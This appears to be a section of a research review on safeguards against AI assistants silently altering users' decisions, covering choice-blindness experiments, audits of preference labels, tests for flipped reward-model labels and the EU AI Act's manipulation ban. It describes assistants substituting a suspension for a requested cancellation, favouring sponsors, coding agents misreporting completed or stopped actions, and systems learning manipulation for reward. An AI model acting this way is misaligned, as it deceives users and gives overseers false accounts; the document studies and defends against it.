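When an assistant acts on a user's decision, the developer should check that it followed the user's instruction before using the user's rating for training. The gym member's thumbs-up should count only if the letter cancels his membership, as he asked. The rating can then help teach the assistant to write good cancellation letters without teaching it that a suspension is an acceptable substitute.

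## Safeguards for conversations and for data collection

Checking a letter against the user's instruction can keep a misleading rating out of the training data, but by then the gym member has already sent the letter. A safeguard has to work during the conversation to protect him, and researchers have tested few such safeguards directly.

| What goes wrong | Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The user doesn't compare the assistant's version with his own words | Show the two side by side | No test with altered decisions |
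| The assistant changes a decision silently | Mark the change and ask the user to approve it | Yang proposes this but has not tested it |
| The assistant acts before the user has checked | Ask for confirmation | Indirect: 61 people got a similar question, and fewer finished the task |
| A wrong preference stays in memory | Let users inspect and correct entries | No test of whether users find planted errors |
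| The assistant favors a sponsor | Warn users and label sponsored items | Tested on US e-book readers, with no reliable effect on their choices |
| The assistant shapes a view the user is still forming | Have users write their view down first | Indirect: people who had recorded their opinions weeks earlier still shifted |

The interface should quote the user's instruction word for word. If the assistant paraphrases "cancel" as "take a break," its wording will match the suspension letter and hide the substitution. Glassman and colleagues favor a similar approach for long documents. Their tool keeps the whole text on the screen instead of summarizing it and makes the important words stand out, which they say lets people read faster without understanding less. They are wary of adding a second AI to flag the first one's mistakes, because users would then have to check the second one too.

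Asking people to confirm a decision can deter them from acting. In Yang's experiment, the share of people who sent a letter fell by about 28 percentage points when the assistant first asked whether they wanted its view. Some of those who sent nothing may have had useful second thoughts. The assistant was also offering advice, so a plain "Send this cancellation letter?" might deter fewer people. Yang suggests keeping such pauses for decisions with enough at stake.

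Users who are often asked to confirm actions can also start approving them out of habit. If an assistant gets one action in 500 wrong, a user will approve about 500 correct ones for each mistake. Vogel's online face experiment suggests that such a long run of correct actions makes the mistake easier to miss, since participants who didn't expect swaps were less likely to catch their first one the later it came. An assistant should therefore ask for confirmation mainly when an action is costly, hard to undo or different from the instruction, and the button should be labeled with the effect ("Suspend membership") instead of "OK."

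Users also need to know what happened after they approved or stopped something. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public incidents with AI coding agents, describes agents that reported an error for a change that had gone through, or returned to the same stalled step after being stopped. It recommends a lasting record that separates completed actions from canceled ones. Developers can test part of this without users. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) has agents cancel subscriptions in 288 scenarios, and in some of them the agent has a standing instruction to refuse offers and pauses. An agent passes only if it cancels, doesn't overshare in the exit survey and reports truthfully what happened.

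Each saved preference should show the user's original sentence, its date and whether the user stated it as a rule. Yang describes a programmer who wanted to learn and so had told an assistant not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. If the assistant had only inferred the rule, it would not have had the programmer's permission to decline.

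Writing a view down before a conversation probably works better if the user can still see it later. The people whose opinions shifted even though they had recorded them weeks earlier did not have their old answers in front of them. Nobody appears to have tested keeping the written view visible, and doing so might also make people cling to a first view that good advice should change.

### The 2018 warning experiment

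Warnings are an alternative that takes users almost no effort. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2018) tested them on 119 people, mostly psychology students. Participants watched four films of minor crimes and tried to identify the people in them from sets of six photographs, with the option of saying that the person wasn't there. Two days later, they imagined being in court and wrote down their reasons for each decision about a perpetrator. For two of the four perpetrators, the experimenters presented a face the participant had not picked.

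One group first read a reminder that "procedural errors can occur in eyewitness identification procedures." A second group read the same reminder only after explaining all four decisions. A third group, also after explaining their decisions, read a longer warning that described how the wrong person was tried after a procedural error and asked them to rely only on their own memory. The fourth group got no warning. Everyone then filled in a questionnaire, where they were first asked whether they had noticed anything strange. They were then told that some participants had received swapped faces, and asked whether this had happened to them and which faces were wrong.

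The counts below follow from the odds ratios and sample sizes in the paper.

| Group | Objected at once | Detected by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before the swaps | 17 of 56 swaps (30%) | 34 (61%) |
| No warning | 10 of 52 (19%) | 34 (65%) |
| Same warning afterwards | 9 of 66 (14%) | 45 (68%) |
| Longer warning afterwards | 9 of 64 (14%) | 32 (50%) |

The early warning made detection faster but did not increase total detection. The gain in speed is less certain than the abstract suggests, because the group warned early objected immediately significantly more often than the two groups warned later, but not significantly more often than the group with no warning (p = .185).

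That last comparison is weak because both groups were small. The groups warned later had not yet read a warning when the swaps happened either, so all three groups can serve as the comparison. Together they objected at once to 28 of 182 swaps (15%), about half the rate of the group warned early. This makes it more likely that the early warning really led people to object sooner, although the comparison was made after the fact.

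The totals are hard to interpret because the questionnaire gave everyone a more specific warning than any the researchers were testing. Sagana and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire may have produced the largest increase in detection. The experiment can't show how the groups would have compared if nobody had mentioned swaps. An assistant's users get no such questionnaire, and an objection made after the letter has gone out may be too late. A one-line warning would therefore be worth including even if it only sped up detection.

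### Why a specific cue may work better

People who get a general warning learn that mistakes happen, but not what to compare to catch them. Vogel's warned participants knew to compare each face with their choice, and they missed less than half as many swaps as the other participants. People warned about a biased writing assistant had no similar comparison to make, and the warnings did not help.

A more detailed warning does not necessarily improve detection. In the 2018 experiment, the longer warning led to significantly less detection overall than the short one given at the same point, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The longer warning described how an error might happen but didn't point to any particular face.

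People also notice some changes more easily than others. Participants who had picked nobody and then received a face detected the change more often than those who received a different face from the one they picked. The gap was much larger in an earlier study by the same group, where people missed 12–18% of the first kind of change and 71–82% of the second. A good cue might make a substitution look like the first kind, with wording such as "You asked to end your membership, but this letter keeps it."

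Sagana and colleagues considered it unrealistic to warn witnesses that a change had occurred, because the police would not know about it. An assistant's software has the user's typed instruction, so it can show that instruction beside every letter without knowing which letters are wrong. Researchers could test whether this helps users notice wrong letters by repeating Yang's experiment and quoting the instruction above the letter for a random half of participants.

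### Safeguards for preference labels

The safeguards for labels have a little more evidence behind them, but most of it shows that a problem exists, not that fixing it leads to a better assistant.

| What goes wrong | Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator would choose differently another day | Repeat pairs without showing the earlier choice | Ten people repeated 68% of 75 judgments |
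| An answer's position affects the choice | Reverse the order on some of the repeats | Mixed: one study found a slight lean toward the second answer, another found none |
| Close calls look like firm preferences | Record confidence and allow "no preference" | The same ten people repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones |
| Annotators approve records without reading them | Plant known swaps | In Wu's test, 50 people missed 91% |
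| Immediate approval doesn't last | Compare ratings given at once with ratings given later | Some users regretted messages an assistant wrote for them, but nobody has tested the comparison as a filter |

Annotators should record their confidence before they see anything else. In the 2018 experiment, average confidence fell from 69% to 44% after participants saw a swapped face, but only from 71% to 66% when nothing had changed. A rating taken later therefore partly measures the annotator's reaction to what they are shown. Use of the "no preference" option should also be monitored, because a hurried annotator may choose it to avoid reading.

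Planted swaps should appear on a page where annotators review their choices, with the original labels stored safely elsewhere. Wu explained the deception in writing at the end and let participants withdraw their data, but nobody did. On a platform where people work for months, that explanation will make them suspicious of later pages, so one swap per person is the most informative design. The platform shouldn't cut anyone's pay for missing the swap, since most of Wu's participants didn't object to any of the swaps they were shown.

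To collect delayed feedback, a developer can randomly ask some users for a rating immediately and others a week later, with the conversation in front of them. Asking the same person both times would encourage them to repeat their first rating. The main drawback is that fewer people will answer after a week, and those who do may not be typical users.

Wu also proposes, but does not test, preference tournaments with consistency checks. If an annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the choices are inconsistent, and the developer can detect this without showing any pair twice.

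### A small audit

Suppose a developer picks 200 labeled pairs at random and shows them to the same annotators two weeks later. The annotators reverse their choice on 30 pairs, or 15%. The 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 21% if the judgments are independent. If 20 annotators each repeated ten pairs and some were much less consistent than others, a range of 8% to 22% would be more realistic.

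If every annotator has a fixed preference, the formula for repeated judgments turns the reversal rate *d* into an error rate *e*:

*e* = (1 − √(1 − 2*d*)) / 2

With *d* at 15%, *e* is about 8%, and the first margin of error gives a range of roughly 6% to 12%. But the same 30 reversals could also occur if annotators had no preference on 30% of the pairs and guessed, but made no mistakes on the rest. They would reverse half of the pairs they guessed on, which is 15% of the total. Confidence ratings would help tell these explanations apart, because reversals caused by guessing should cluster among the pairs that annotators found close.

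If the developer had swapped the order of the answers in half of the repeats, and 20 of the 30 reversals came from that half, that would be only borderline evidence of an order effect. The positions the annotators picked provide more evidence, because an annotator who changes their answer after the swap has picked the same position twice. If the annotator picked the first position both times in 16 of those 20 reversals, annotators probably favor whichever answer comes first.

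The audit can't reveal errors that annotators repeat. Someone who always prefers the longer answer, or who believes a false claim both times, looks perfectly reliable. A user also looks reliable if an assistant has steered them to a lasting new preference. Annotators who remember their first choice will also look more consistent than they are.

### Statistical tests for corrupted labels

Wu used two tests to detect flipped labels that barely affected a reward model's accuracy. The simpler one, McNemar's test, compares two models on the same test pairs and looks only at pairs that one model ranks correctly and the other doesn't:

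χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

Here *b* counts the pairs that only the model trained on the original labels gets right, and *c* counts those that only the suspect model gets right. If neither model is better, *b* and *c* should be about equal. With 10% of labels flipped, Wu's models disagreed on about 11% of the 8,552 test pairs, but accuracy fell by just 0.9 points because most of the disagreements cancelled out. That makes *b* about 522 and *c* about 445, which gives a χ² of 6.1, above the usual cutoff of 3.84.

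| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy | Comparisons in which McNemar's test found a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 64% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 100% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 100% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 100% |

McNemar's test needs a reference model trained on labels known to be clean, which a developer who doubts the only available labels doesn't have. Two models can also differ by chance, since training starts from random settings.

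The second test accounts for chance by training five models on each version of the labels. It records which option each model chooses in every test pair, then checks whether the two groups' choices differ more than they would if shuffled at random. It detected every level of flipping, including 10%. But it still requires two groups to compare, and in Wu's experiment one of them was trained on the original labels.

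A developer without clean labels could compare two batches, such as labels from before and after a change to the annotation page. A difference would show that something had changed, but not which batch was better. Experts could help determine that by carefully relabeling a random sample. Noise-robust training would still need this check because it relies on assumptions about the errors.

### The EU ban on manipulative techniques

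Some substitutions could be illegal in the European Union because Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans certain manipulative uses of AI. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. A July 2026 amendment added two other prohibitions and, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, did not roll back anything already in force.

The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* list four conditions, all of which must hold:

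1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behavior. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

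The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices are not binding. Authoritative interpretation belongs to the Court of Justice of the European Union (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

The gym and the company that supplies its assistant could both meet the first condition. A suspension letter presented as the requested cancellation also looks deceptive, since the Commission counts misleading information that deceives people, even if nobody intended it to. The guidelines include systems that learn to manipulate because manipulation earns reward in training on human feedback. They are more lenient about incidental manipulation and invented facts when the provider has taken suitable precautions, so one careless summary would probably fall outside the ban.

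An experiment like Yang's would be relevant evidence for the third condition, because people sent suspension letters only when the assistant had made the substitution. The gym could reply that its customers saw the letter and may have agreed with it. That would be a serious defense, because Yang's data do not show what people understood when they sent the letter. But showing that customers noticed the influence would not be enough, since the guidelines also cover people who know they are being manipulated but cannot resist it.

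Significant harm is probably the hardest condition to meet. The Commission considers how severe, lasting and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A substitution that cost one customer a few months of gym fees would probably not qualify, while one that left someone without health insurance might. The law's introductory text, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes harms that accumulate over time, but it is unclear how far many small losses would count. The guidelines call for a narrow reading because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

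EU consumer law may suit the gym case better because it does not require significant harm. A business can break it with a misleading practice that is likely to change an average consumer's decision about a purchase or contract. Even accurate information can mislead if the business presents it in a distorting way, which matters for assistants that steer by choosing what to mention. Under *Recital 29* of the AI Act, advertising is not manipulative in itself, and being open about an assistant's aims helps keep persuasion lawful.

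The Commission encourages transparency and user control as precautions. A company would have better evidence that it had taken these precautions if it showed each customer his instruction beside the letter and recorded what he approved. That record would also help a customer prove that he had asked to cancel.
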